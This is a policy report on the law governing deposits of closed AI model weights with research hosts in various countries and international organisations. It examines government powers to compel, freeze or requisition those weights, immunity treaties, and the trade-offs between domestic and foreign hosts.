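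Apple brought a claim in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. The government wanted to keep the existence of the case secret, but in April 2025 the tribunal disclosed the parties and the subject of the claim. That August, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. The tribunal later dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple began a second in July 2026.

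Throughout, the government would neither confirm nor deny that a notice existed. The Information Commissioner's Office upheld that position under freedom of information law in February 2026, in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*. The tribunal rejected it on 19 November. According to *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the judges found that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised briefings to newspapers, contrary to the government's own policy. The government had also let Apple brief the US attorney general and vice president but forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress, according to a letter from two members of Congress quoted in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026).

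The content of the notice is still secret, and nobody has ruled on whether it is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple's first two grounds, which the tribunal can decide in public, concern whether the power extends to interception outside Britain and whether ministers can use it to regulate the security companies offer their customers. The second question matters to any host that plans to protect a deposit by limiting its own access.

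The British government says the notice only requires Apple to maintain its ability to help investigators. The public learned of the notice because officials talked to the press and the American government complained loudly. A university holding one company's model could not rely on either happening, so a notice to it might stay secret much longer.

### British investment control and requisition

Under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, ministers can review deals in which someone gains control of sensitive assets. The Act lists source code, algorithms and software as examples. Someone gains control by acquiring a right that lets them use the asset, and use includes altering it. A deposit agreement that lets a British university run and fine-tune a model seems to count as such a deal, even though the developer keeps ownership.

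Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can call in a deal before anyone signs it, or up to five years afterwards, as long as they act within six months of learning of it. They can freeze the deal with an interim order while they decide, and a final order can impose conditions or unwind it (Lewis Silkin, *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, 2023). In July 2022 the government used the Act to stop the University of Manchester licensing image-sensor technology to a Chinese company. A deposit of model weights by an American developer at a British university is an unlikely target. Intervention becomes more likely if the university shares its access with a foreign partner, since that partner may also gain control.

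These orders are public, apart from sensitive details. The owner can seek judicial review, normally within 28 days, but has no general right to compensation. The Act does not let ministers take a copy of the weights.

Requisition is a more remote possibility. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make emergency regulations that requisition or confiscate property "with or without compensation". The regulations lapse after 30 days and must comply with human rights law, which normally requires payment when a state takes property. No government appears to have used this power. In wartime, ministers might rely on older prerogative powers, but in 1920 the House of Lords held that the government could not use these to avoid paying for a London hotel it had taken over under a statute that promised compensation.

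### The European Commission's access to models

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, either to judge a company's compliance when the documents it has supplied are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm that the most capable models might cause. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Under the Act's timetable, this power has applied since 2 August 2026.

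Article 92 does not mention weights. The Commission could argue that "technical means" covers them, and that some tests require white-box access. A developer could reply that the Commission must choose a proportionate method, and that an interface exposing the model's internals would work as well without the developer handing over a copy.

The Commission's request for access under Article 92 goes to the model's provider, the company that developed it and put it on the market, or to the provider's representative in the EU. The Commission can fine only providers for refusing access, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It therefore cannot use Article 92 directly against a host that only stores a model and runs it for researchers.

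A host could lose that protection by taking on another role. If an American developer appointed a European host as its representative under the Act, the Commission could send requests to the host. A host that substantially modified a model and released the result might become a provider itself. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out its evaluations, and a laboratory already running the model would be an obvious choice. The developer would want to know in advance if the Commission was going to evaluate the model using the copy deposited for research.

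A European Commission request for access to a model under Article 92 of the EU AI Act must state its legal basis and purpose, and the Act protects trade secrets that the Commission receives. Article 92 does not stop the provider from talking about a request. The EU's Court of Justice can review the Commission's decisions and cancel or reduce fines. The provider receives no payment for giving access.

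### Orders from EU member states

Police and intelligence powers remain mostly national, but since 18 August 2026 an EU regulation on electronic evidence has let a court in one member state directly order a service provider in another to produce stored data. The provider normally has 10 days, or eight hours in an emergency. The regulation defines content broadly enough to include a weights file, but it binds companies whose service consists largely of storing or processing data for users. A cloud supplier in Dublin would have to obey a Spanish court's order, while a university that stores weights on its own machines might not be covered. A planner should therefore assume that courts in almost all member states can reach weights stored on rented servers anywhere in the EU.

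France, an EU member state, has broad powers under its own national law. After an independent commission gives its opinion, the prime minister can authorise the intelligence services to copy data stored on a computer without telling the people affected. The Council of State, France's highest administrative court, hears complaints, partly in secret. A 2023 law also lets the government requisition any goods, services or company it needs to meet a present or foreseeable threat to essential national activities. The government must compensate only direct material loss, which may be small if the developer still has the original weights.

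### Nexperia and the Dutch Goods Availability Act

Nexperia, a Nijmegen company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order concerning Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 statute meant to secure supplies in an emergency. No minister had used the act this way before. Karremans cited serious governance failings and a risk that essential technological knowledge would leave Europe.

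For up to a year, the order barred Nexperia from moving assets, intellectual property, operations or staff without approval, and it let the minister block or reverse harmful decisions. Nexperia's factories kept working. The public learned of the order only on 12 October.

A parallel case began on 1 October, when Nexperia's managers asked the Enterprise Chamber, a company-law court in Amsterdam, to intervene. The court suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder, and placed almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an independent administrator. Court papers showed that US officials had earlier told the Dutch government that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to avoid American export restrictions.

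China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and car factories in several countries ran short of chips. Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, after 50 days, to help the talks with Beijing. The Enterprise Chamber left its own measures in place when it ordered a formal investigation in February 2026. That case concerned how the owner had run the company, so it did not settle whether the minister's order was lawful.

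The Nexperia case is an imperfect guide for a weight deposit, because Nexperia was a whole company with a Chinese owner and a boardroom dispute, and the Dutch government would treat an American or French developer more favourably. Still, the minister used a 1952 law about goods to stop know-how from leaving the country, and he didn't need to seize any files because he could control the company that held them. A government that feared losing access to an important model could give a host much the same order. The developer would keep legal title to the weights but couldn't take back its copy or have it deleted.

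### Switzerland

Swiss prosecutors can order anyone in the country to hand over evidence, and can search for and seize it if the holder refuses, normally without a judge's prior approval. The holder has three days to ask for the files to be sealed until a court decides, but since a 2024 reform, business secrecy alone is probably no longer sufficient grounds. Prosecutors can also order the people involved to keep quiet for a limited time.

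Switzerland's telecommunications surveillance law covers identifying users and intercepting communications, and a court must approve interception. A host with a messaging system might have duties under the law, but a weights file would not be the usual target.

Switzerland's Intelligence Service Act, in force since 2017, is closer to the British hacking power. The federal intelligence service can break into computer systems to obtain information about threats such as terrorism, espionage and weapons proliferation. The Federal Administrative Court must authorise the operation, and the defence minister must then approve it after consulting the foreign and justice ministers. In urgent cases the service can start first and apply to the court within 24 hours. It must normally notify the person it watched within a month of the operation's end, though it can postpone this. A developer is therefore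 more likely to find out eventually in Switzerland than in Britain, where targets are generally not told.

The Swiss constitution lets the government issue temporary emergency ordinances to meet serious threats. The government used this power in March 2023 to push through UBS's takeover of the failing bank Credit Suisse. Relying partly on such an ordinance, the financial regulator wiped out bonds worth about 16.5 billion francs, many of them held by foreign investors. In October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled the write-off unlawful because it lacked a sufficient legal basis, and the regulator said it would appeal. The bondholders got independent review, but only more than two and a half years after the write-off.

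The Swiss army can also requisition movable property while troops are on active service, for appropriate compensation. The constitution guarantees full compensation for expropriation. Swiss criminal procedure lets an innocent third party claim appropriate damages for losses caused by an investigation, which is more generous than the American rule on evidence. A developer would still need to prove its loss.

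Besides maintaining an export control list, the Swiss government can adopt sanctions that its main trading partners impose. It adopted the EU's measures against Russia in February 2022 and froze several billion francs of Russian assets. If sanctions covered a developer's owner, a Swiss host might have to freeze the weights the developer deposited.

### What neutrality protects

Neutrality does not limit a country's power to demand weights held on its own territory, although people sometimes propose a neutral host because they expect it to stand apart from government demands. A Swiss court order for weights in Zurich is as binding as a British order for weights in London. Neutrality in international law comes mainly from the Hague Conventions of 1907, which forbid a neutral state to take part in wars between other states, for instance by supplying them with troops or arms, and forbid the warring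 states to violate its territory. Neither rule limits what the neutral state's own police, prosecutors and intelligence service can do there.

Swiss neutrality does not keep out foreign intelligence services. Crypto AG, a company in the canton of Zug, sold cipher machines to more than 100 countries, and some buyers presumably chose them because they were Swiss. American and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and could read much of the traffic. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known about the operation since 1993.

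A host country's neutrality can make it harder for a developer to recover deposited weights. Switzerland refused to let Germany pass Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine because Swiss rules bar the export of war material to countries at war. If Switzerland classed a model with strong military uses as war material, a developer whose government was fighting a war might not get its copy back.

Militarily neutral EU countries such as Austria and Ireland offer even less separation, because courts elsewhere in the Union can send electronic evidence orders to providers there. A developer has good reasons to consider Switzerland that don't depend on its neutrality, including stable courts, strong universities and a willingness to prosecute people who collect evidence there for foreign states.

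### Canada, Singapore and the Gulf

Canada can demand much the same things as Britain, through procedures closer to those of the United States. A judge can order anyone to produce data relevant to a crime and can forbid them to disclose the order for a set period, though they can ask the court to cancel or change it. The intelligence service needs approval from the Federal Court, which since 2024 can also issue production orders. The Emergencies Act allows requisition in some emergencies, with compensation. Courts found that the government acted unreasonably when it last invoked the Act, against the truckers' protests of 2022. A bill of June 2025 proposed secret capability orders much like the British notices, and a planner would need to check what has since become law.

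In Singapore, a police officer can issue a written order for a document or other thing without going to a judge, and officers investigating serious offences can search computers and require staff to help. The Cybersecurity Act lets officials copy data while investigating serious incidents. A host can challenge an order in court, but usually after the fact. The Requisition of Resources Act allows the government to take property for defence and certain other public purposes, with compensation.

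In the United Arab Emirates, a host may offer a site in one of the financial free zones in Dubai or Abu Dhabi, which have their own English-language courts and commercial laws modelled on English ones. Those laws will govern the deposit agreement. Federal criminal law still applies in the zones, so federal prosecutors can demand the weights. The constitution provides for just compensation for expropriation. Outsiders know little about how the security services use their powers, and no British-style tribunal hears complaints against the services.

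In the Gulf, ownership matters as much as statute. Many big computing companies there belong to sovereign funds or have close ties to ruling families. Saudi Arabia's Humain, for example, belongs to the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. A state that controls a host's board may not need a legal order to obtain the weights.

### China's National Intelligence Law

Western governments often cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 as the reason not to trust Chinese companies with data. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support intelligence work in accordance with the law and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require that help. Their officers can inspect files and use a company's communications equipment and premises, paying for any damage. Anyone who obstructs them can be detained for up to 15 days or prosecuted.

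Some scholars of Chinese law think Western readers exaggerate Article 7, because it states a general duty and leaves the details to other rules. A British national security notice can also compel a company to help an intelligence service and keep that help secret. But a Judicial Commissioner must approve the British notice, and a company can take the government to a tribunal and win on an issue, as Apple did. The Chinese law requires no judge's approval, and a company has no realistic prospect of suing an intelligence agency.

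Few Western developers would deposit closed weights in China, so Chinese law matters more when a host elsewhere has a Chinese parent or rents machines from a Chinese supplier. Beijing can put pressure on the parent's or supplier's staff in China.

### The answers by country

| Host state | What officials can order | Who decides | Secrecy | Review | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Copy, use for intelligence services, freeze, unwinding of the deposit | Minister or police chief; judge for police production orders | Strict for warrants and notices | Judicial Commissioner beforehand; tribunal or court afterwards | Share of compliance costs; award if unlawful |
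| EU (Commission) | Access to the model, from its provider | Commission | None imposed on the provider | EU Court of Justice | None |
| Netherlands (Nexperia) | Ban on moving assets, know-how or staff | Minister | Order public after 12 days | Courts, afterwards | None in the order |
| France | Copy, requisition | Prime minister or government | Strict for intelligence | Commission's opinion beforehand; Council of State | Direct loss only, for requisition |
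| Switzerland | Copy, freeze, requisition | Prosecutor; intelligence service with court and minister; government in emergencies | Time-limited; later notice of intelligence operations | Court beforehand for intelligence; otherwise mostly afterwards | Full for expropriation; possible for evidence |
| Canada | Copy, requisition in emergencies | Judge; government in emergencies | Court can impose it for a set period | Judge beforehand | For emergency measures |
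| Singapore | Copy, help from staff, requisition | Police officer or minister | Depends on the statute | Courts, mostly afterwards | For requisition |
| United Arab Emirates | Copy, expropriation | Prosecutor or security service | Little public information | Limited for security services | Constitutional promise for expropriation |
| China | Copy, help with intelligence work | Intelligence agency | Strict | No judge required | For damage to property used |

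## International organisations and data embassies as hosts

Governments have signed treaties agreeing not to use their compulsory powers against international organisations, which are bodies that states create by treaty, or against a few data centres that hold another country's records. If such a host held a developer's weights, the local police could not lawfully enter and copy them. But these treaties are meant to protect states and their organisations, and do not clearly cover a private company's model.

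### How an organisation gets immunity

An international organisation usually relies on a treaty among its members and a headquarters agreement with the country where it has its offices. Many later texts borrow from the UN's 1946 convention on its privileges and immunities. Under the convention, the UN has immunity from "every form of legal process" unless it expressly waives that immunity (FCDO, 1950). Nobody may search or requisition the UN's property, and its archives are inviolable, which means that officials may not search or seize them even with a warrant that would be valid elsewhere.

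CERN, the particle physics laboratory outside Geneva whose site crosses the French border, is the closest example of an international research host. Under the Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l'Organisation Européenne pour la Recherche* (1955), Swiss officials may not enter CERN's premises without the express consent of its Director-General. They also may not search, requisition or confiscate its property, wherever it is and whoever holds it. Swiss prosecutors can normally search a university without asking a judge first, but they would need CERN's permission to enter its computer centre. France has its own agreement with CERN, and CERN's *Protocol on the privileges and immunities* (2004) gives similar protection in the other member states that have joined the protocol.

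Switzerland's 1955 agreement with CERN preserves its right to take "toutes les précautions utiles" (all useful precautions) for its own security. It must contact CERN as quickly as circumstances allow to agree on measures to protect CERN's interests. A government that feared a deposited model could help someone build a weapon might rely on this clause, and the agreement does not define how far the precautions can go. Either side can take a dispute to a tribunal of three arbitrators. If they try to revise the agreement and fail, either can end it on two years' notice, which would give a developer time to get its copy deleted.

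### Whether a company's weights are archives

While the weights stay on CERN's own disks in CERN's own building, the protection of premises and property is probably enough, and it hardly matters whether they also count as archives. It matters when a copy is on a contractor's machine or a rented backup server, because that copy is outside CERN's premises and on a disk CERN doesn't own. The developer must then rely on the Protocol's rule on archives, which has no geographical limit.

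The Protocol protects "all documents in whatever form held by the Organization or belonging to it". The UN convention and the Swiss agreement also cover documents that the organisation either holds or owns. On the broad reading, weights that CERN holds are therefore protected even though the developer owns them. The phrase "in whatever form" answers the objection that a file of numbers is not a document.

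Practice at the World Intellectual Property Organization in Geneva gives the broad reading some support. The organisation receives patent applications from private companies and keeps them confidential until publication, normally 18 months after the first filing. These files contain the applicants' trade secrets, and the system would be much less attractive if national police could search them.

On the narrow reading, an organisation's "archives" are the records of its work, and a working model that a company stores with it looks more like other property kept on its premises. The purpose of immunity also supports this reading, because states grant it so that an organisation can do its job without interference. CERN's immunity from legal process covers only its "official activities". Its founding convention of 1953 confines those to nuclear research and related work, and requires CERN to publish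 its results or make them generally available. A host state could argue that its parliament did not agree to protect the storage of a company's secret model.

National legislation can also be narrower than the treaty. *The International Organisations (Immunities and Privileges) (Scotland) Order 2009* gives CERN's "official archives" the same inviolability as a diplomatic mission's. A Scottish prosecutor who wanted a backup copy of model weights held in Edinburgh could argue that it was not part of the official archives.

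In 1987 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a document from the archives of the International Tin Council lost its protection once staff with authority to do so had passed it to an outsider. This suggests that if an international organisation hosts a model's weights, a fine-tuned version or a set of recorded activations would lose its protection when the organisation sends it to a researcher's university. The developer's own copy of the weights has no protection, since the organisation neither owns nor holds it.

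No court appears to have ruled on a private company's model. The broad reading fits the treaty text better, but a court would accept it more readily if the organisation's own scientists studied the weights as part of its official programme. If the organisation merely stored them for a fee, it would be open to the objection that a company was using its immunity. CERN could treat research on the weights as part of its official programme only if the research served physics or its member states extended its purposes.

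### The developer cannot prevent a waiver

The immunity belongs to the organisation, so the organisation can waive it without asking the developer. At the UN, a waiver must be express, and it never extends to measures of execution, the steps by which a court enforces its judgment. At CERN, the Council decides and each member state has one vote, so neither Switzerland nor France can force a waiver alone. A non-member state such as the United States has no vote, but it can put pressure on member states.

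CERN also promises in the Protocol to help member states with "the proper administration of justice" and to prevent abuse of its immunities. Suppose Swiss police suspect a visiting researcher of stealing a deposited model and ask for a copy to compare with a file on his laptop. CERN could refuse, but might find that hard to justify. It could instead offer to compare the files itself and give the police the result.

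A developer also has weaker legal remedies against an immune host. If a careless administrator at CERN leaks the weights, the developer cannot sue CERN in a Swiss court unless the Council agrees. The Protocol requires an arbitration clause in CERN's written contracts, except those with staff, and CERN's immunity does not block enforcement of the resulting award. The developer can therefore get damages, but arbitrators cannot use police to stop a leak in progress.

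### Estonia's data in Luxembourg

A data embassy is a data centre in one country that holds files protected by another country's law or immunity. Estonia, which runs most of its public services online, wanted copies of essential state records abroad in case of invasion or a severe cyberattack. It could have put servers in an ordinary embassy and relied on the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which protects embassies. But Laura Kask, a lawyer on the Estonian side, says in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* that Estonia "didn't want to be the first to go to court" to find out whether the convention applied.

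Estonia and Luxembourg signed a separate agreement in June 2017, reproduced in the Luxembourg Chamber of Deputies' *Projet de loi* (2017). It avoids the dispute about archives by stating that all data and information systems Estonia stores in the premises "shall be regarded as archives of the Republic of Estonia". Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's approval, except in a fire or similar emergency, and the equipment is immune from every form of legal process. Either country can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then hand over the archives and equipment only to an Estonian representative, and must protect them like its own archives if it cannot identify one.

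The Luxembourg government told its parliament that the centre, though popularly called a data embassy, is not an embassy in law. It also said that the agreement gives no privileges or immunities to individuals, so an engineer who maintains the servers can receive a court order.

A private company cannot open a data embassy in Luxembourg. The Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg* reports that the second one, opened in July 2021, belongs to another state, Monaco. A developer could use one only through a government. Luxembourg's agreement with Estonia covers assets that Estonia stores on its equipment, whether or not Estonia owns them, so an Estonian state laboratory could in theory accept a copy of a developer's weights and keep it there. But the premises exist to host "Estonian data and information systems", and the agreement forbids uses incompatible with that purpose, so Luxembourg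 could reasonably object to storing a French company's model. Even if Luxembourg agreed, Estonia would have complete control of the copy, and the developer would have exchanged dependence on one government for dependence on another.

### Bahrain's cloud law

Bahrain's *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (Ministry of Legal Affairs, 2018) applies to customers, including private companies, from foreign countries that the cabinet has designated, if they use a designated data centre in Bahrain. The courts and authorities of the customer's own country have exclusive jurisdiction over the customer's content. The decree's definition of content covers software, data and "any computational results" that the customer or its users derive from the service. It would therefore cover the weights and most of what researchers produced with them on the same machines.

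A private developer can qualify under Bahrain's decree, which replaces Bahraini jurisdiction over the content with that of the customer's country. The content is therefore not inviolable, because that country's orders to disclose, preserve or give access to it bind the cloud provider. When such an order is final and can no longer be appealed, Bahrain's courts or its attorney general must enforce it on request. If an American developer moved a deposit of weights to Bahrain, American authorities could get Bahraini help in obtaining it.

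Jurisdiction therefore depends on the customer, who is whoever signs the cloud contract and may not own the weights. If a French developer rents the machines itself, French authorities have jurisdiction. If it gives the weights to an American university that rents the machines, American authorities have jurisdiction. The decree requires a provider that receives a foreign order to send a copy to the Bahraini attorney general, but does not require it to tell the customer.

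Bahrain's cabinet can remove a country or data centre from its list, and the protection then lasts another 120 days. A developer would have to check that its own country and the chosen data centre are both listed before relying on the decree, and recheck periodically. Estonia's 24-month period is set by a treaty, whereas Bahrain could amend its decree without consulting any other country.

### Saudi Arabia's draft

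In April 2025, Saudi Arabia's technology regulator, CST, opened a month of public consultation on a draft Global AI Hub Law that proposes three versions of the data embassy. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes the draft's data embassies as private data centres that host a foreign entity's data and services under foreign law.

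- A private hub holds only the data of a foreign state that has signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia, and operates under that state's law, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. A developer does not qualify.
- An extended hub lets a private data centre operator host services on a similar basis. The regulator aims it at large AI and cloud companies and their customers around the world. A developer might qualify as the operator or as a customer, but only if its government, or another one, has made the necessary agreement.
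- A virtual hub is closest to the Bahraini law. An approved provider runs it, and the law of the customer's home country governs the data, as Al Tamimi & Company (2025) explain. A developer from a designated country could be a customer.

In a virtual hub, the home country's authorities would have powers of investigation and enforcement over the content, so the developer would face the same problem as in Bahrain. Saudi Arabia could also revoke approvals to protect national interests or because of a diplomatic dispute. With the transition period for virtual hubs, a dispute with the United States could leave an American developer 120 days to move or delete the deposit.

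The draft may never become law in this form. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, an undated law firm guide, reports that it "has not been enacted to date". A developer offered space in a Saudi data embassy should ask which enacted law or signed treaty protects it.

### The Criminal Court and its American suppliers

The International Criminal Court's headquarters agreement with the Netherlands makes its premises and archives inviolable. In February 2025 President Trump declared a national emergency over the court's investigations of Americans and Israelis. His administration used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which could also be used to freeze a foreign developer's weights, to sanction the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. By December it had sanctioned eleven of the court's judges and prosecutors.

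The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to a Swiss provider, that banks had blocked his accounts in Britain, and that the court's American staff risked arrest if they went home. Microsoft said it had never suspended services to the court itself and had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. In October the court confirmed it was replacing Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

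The International Criminal Court's immunity worked as the Dutch had promised, since nobody entered its building or seized its files. The American government interfered with the court's work by acting on companies and people under American jurisdiction. The same method would work against an organisation hosting weights, which would probably depend on American chips and software and want American researchers. Sanctions on the organisation's head might be enough to make a supplier stop maintaining the machines, which would halt the research without giving Washington a copy of the weights.

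A government could also get a copy through staff. CERN's officials have immunity for acts they perform in their jobs, but only in countries that have agreed to respect it, and the United States is not a CERN member. An American administrator visiting home could be subpoenaed for weights that she could copy from her laptop, and the prosecutor could argue that her day-to-day control of them is enough to compel her to produce them. CERN would object that the files belong to an international organisation. The judge might well respect that, but the Protocol would not require it. Visiting researchers are more exposed because they generally aren't officials and lack even this immunity.

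### The developer's home state

A host's immunity does not protect the developer at home, where a court can still order the developer to produce the original weights or recall the copy. The host could refuse to delete or return the copy, and the court could not easily punish it. The developer would still be under the order and would have to show the court that it had done everything it could to comply.

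The developer also needs any export licence that its home state requires to deliver the weights. The 1955 Swiss agreement exempts CERN from import and export restrictions only for publications, and closed weights are not publications. The exemption also binds Switzerland, whereas another state would normally issue the licence.

Protection is somewhat stronger when the home state belongs to the organisation. The United States joined the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations in 1970, so an American court should treat UN archives as inviolable wherever they are. That would prevent an order to the UN to hand over its copy of the weights, but an order to the developer about its own copy would still be valid.

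### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

States have already entrusted one kind of sensitive material to an international organisation that stores it in a host country. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium at the Ulba metallurgical plant in Öskemen, eastern Kazakhstan. This uranium is ordinary power-station fuel and would need much more enrichment before it could be used in a bomb. The reserve is meant to keep a country's reactors running if its supplier cuts it off for political reasons, which gives the country less reason to build its own enrichment plant.

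The agency's board approved the project in December 2010. Donors gave about $150 million, including $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, with the investor Warren Buffett's backing. Kazakhstan signed a host-state agreement in August 2015, the building opened two years later, and the last of the uranium arrived in December 2019. The 90 tonnes, stored in 60 steel cylinders, are roughly enough to fill the core of one large reactor.

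A weight deposit could use the agreement's division of responsibilities. The agency owns the uranium and decides who gets it, while the Kazakh plant stores and guards it under Kazakh safety and security rules. The agency's board set the conditions for release before any fuel arrived. To receive fuel, a country must have lost its supply, be unable to replace it on the market, and accept the agency's inspections of its nuclear sites. Setting these rules in advance makes it harder for the host or a powerful member to invent new ones during a crisis.

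The comparison between model weights and nuclear fuel fails on several points, most importantly copying. An inspector can count 60 cylinders, each holding about a tonne and a half of uranium, and will notice if one is missing. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so inviolability is harder to police for weights than for fuel.

Ownership also differs, because the agency bought its uranium, while a developer might keep title to the weights it deposits. It would then be unclear whether the weights were the organisation's property. The developer could transfer ownership of the deposited copy to the organisation under strict conditions, but few companies would want to sign away a model that cost them a billion dollars.

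Researchers use a model every day, while the uranium stays in storage. Each login and each file of results is another chance for a copy of the model to leave the protected premises. The uranium is also ordinary fuel that a buyer could replace on the world market, and Kazakhstan, as the world's largest uranium producer, has little to gain from seizing 90 tonnes of it. A frontier model has only one source, so a host state might be much more tempted to seize it.

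### Proposals for an international laboratory

Most proposals for a "CERN for AI" concern funding, computing power and shared benefits, and leave open who would keep the weights. Two from 2023 come closer to addressing this. In one of them, *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Lewis Ho and colleagues suggested an AI Safety Project that would gather researchers and computing power on the scale of the big physics collaborations. They recognised that the project would need access to advanced models and that companies might hesitate to provide it. Immunity could be part of the answer to this problem of private deposit, although they do not work out the legal terms.

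Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a more drastic solution, a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI systems. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) The consortium would train its own models in a highly secure facility, so it would own the weights and the narrow reading of "archives" would matter much less. Governments would first have to agree to stop their own companies from competing with it. A developer that wants to deposit a closed model in the next few years cannot wait for that agreement, and would have to negotiate with an existing organisation whose members may not want the responsibility.

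## Choosing between government, university, commercial and foreign hosts

A developer that cannot wait for an international laboratory has to choose an existing host or keep the weights in-house. Keeping them in-house is the natural baseline for comparison. Every host adds some exposure, and the developer can ask whether the research justifies it.

### What researchers lose without a deposit

If the developer does not deposit its weights with a host, researchers work in the developer's offices or send their code to its servers. Governments then gain no new powers and no one new to serve with a legal order.

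A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents the operator cannot read, can narrow the researchers' access further. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial that OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, ran with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. They put a model and the institute's secret biology questions inside an enclave, so Anthropic never saw the questions and the institute never saw the weights. The evaluation took under two hours once the model and questions were in place. But both sides had to approve the code first, which suits a fixed test better than exploratory work, where a researcher may rewrite the code many times a day.

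The developer also chooses which outside researchers to admit. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues that companies are likely to favour collaborators who they think will support their market interests. Critics may therefore wait a long time for access. When the developer retires a model, outside researchers lose access and can no longer repeat their experiments, a problem that *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also raises.

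The case for depositing weights with a host is strongest for research on older models. Work on a model's internals needs the weights and the architecture but perhaps not the latest model, according to *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. A developer that deposits last year's model has less to lose if a government copies it or a thief steals it.

### Why a domestic host looks safer

Any host gives officials someone else they can order to produce the weights. If the host is in the developer's own country, the government that can order the host could already order the developer. A foreign host adds a second government that may seek the weights, while the home government keeps whatever power it had over the developer's copy. Other things being equal, a domestic host therefore adds less exposure.

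A domestic host avoids exposing the weights to another government only if its suppliers are also domestic. An Ohio university that rents its machines from OVHcloud, a French company, also exposes the weights to French legal demands. The effect of using a foreign host depends on where the developer already keeps the weights. A US developer that serves British customers from a data centre in London already has a copy in Britain, so a London host would give the British government another organisation to serve with an order but would not expose the weights to a new government.

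How much the argument is worth depends on how hard the host would resist. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the home government demands the weights during the deposit, and the developer would defeat half of such demands. Without a deposit, the government has a 1% chance of getting a copy. A domestic host that would defeat only one demand in five is an easier target, so the chance rises to

2% × 0.8 = 1.6%.

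Suppose the host is abroad, beyond the home government's reach, and its own government has a 1% chance of making a demand. If this host also defeats one demand in five, foreign compulsion adds 0.8% to the original 1%, for a total of about 1.8%. The domestic host is slightly safer, but only while the chance of a foreign demand is above 0.75%. If the home government can reach the foreign host too, as it could reach the Zurich facility through Boston, the total is about 2.4%, and the domestic host is safer however small the chance of a foreign demand.

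These invented figures illustrate what a developer has to estimate. The case for a domestic host is nearly decisive when the home state can also reach the foreign host. When it cannot, the developer has to decide whether avoiding exposure to another government is worth choosing a domestic host that would defend the weights less well.

### Three replies

A host may fight an order for the weights less hard than their owner would. Microsoft resisted the warrant for emails it stored in Ireland for more than four years because its foreign customers' trust was at stake. A host holding someone else's model has much less at stake. If the order comes under the Defense Production Act, the host also has a defence if the developer sues it for complying. A host under a non-disclosure order can't ask the developer to help with the legal arguments or costs.

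A domestic host also makes the research depend on one government's decisions. If Commerce had addressed its June 2026 letter to a US host, that host would have had to shut out its foreign researchers for 18 days. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the administration asked OpenAI the same month to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer. The government could also ask to vet a host's researchers.

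A copy of the weights that is already abroad may survive U.S. legal compulsion. According to Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, export controls have historically been far less effective on software and data than on physical goods. The U.S. government would find it hard to recover weights from a Geneva laboratory unwilling to return them.

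But most developers will insist on a right to recall their copy, and a home court can order them to exercise that right. The home government can stop updates and forbid its citizens to help the host. It also has more reason to block the export, because it knows it could not retrieve the copy afterwards.

Copying the weights hurts the developer most, which favours a domestic host. Researchers are hurt most when access to the weights is interrupted, so they have a reason to want a copy abroad. A developer choosing the host alone will tend to undervalue a foreign copy, so a funder paying for the research has reason to insist on a say in the choice.

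### Government laboratories

A national laboratory belongs to the government that might demand the weights, so that government can redirect the laboratory without a subpoena. At Los Alamos, for example, the US government owns the site and is the customer of the private contractor that manages it, Triad National Security. Triad works for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons.

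OpenAI's deployment at Los Alamos is the best public example of a government laboratory hosting frontier model weights. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) describes an agreement, announced that January, to work with Microsoft to put one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that scientists from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would share. For nuclear security work, OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances. It announced no limit on copying the weights and no date for their return.

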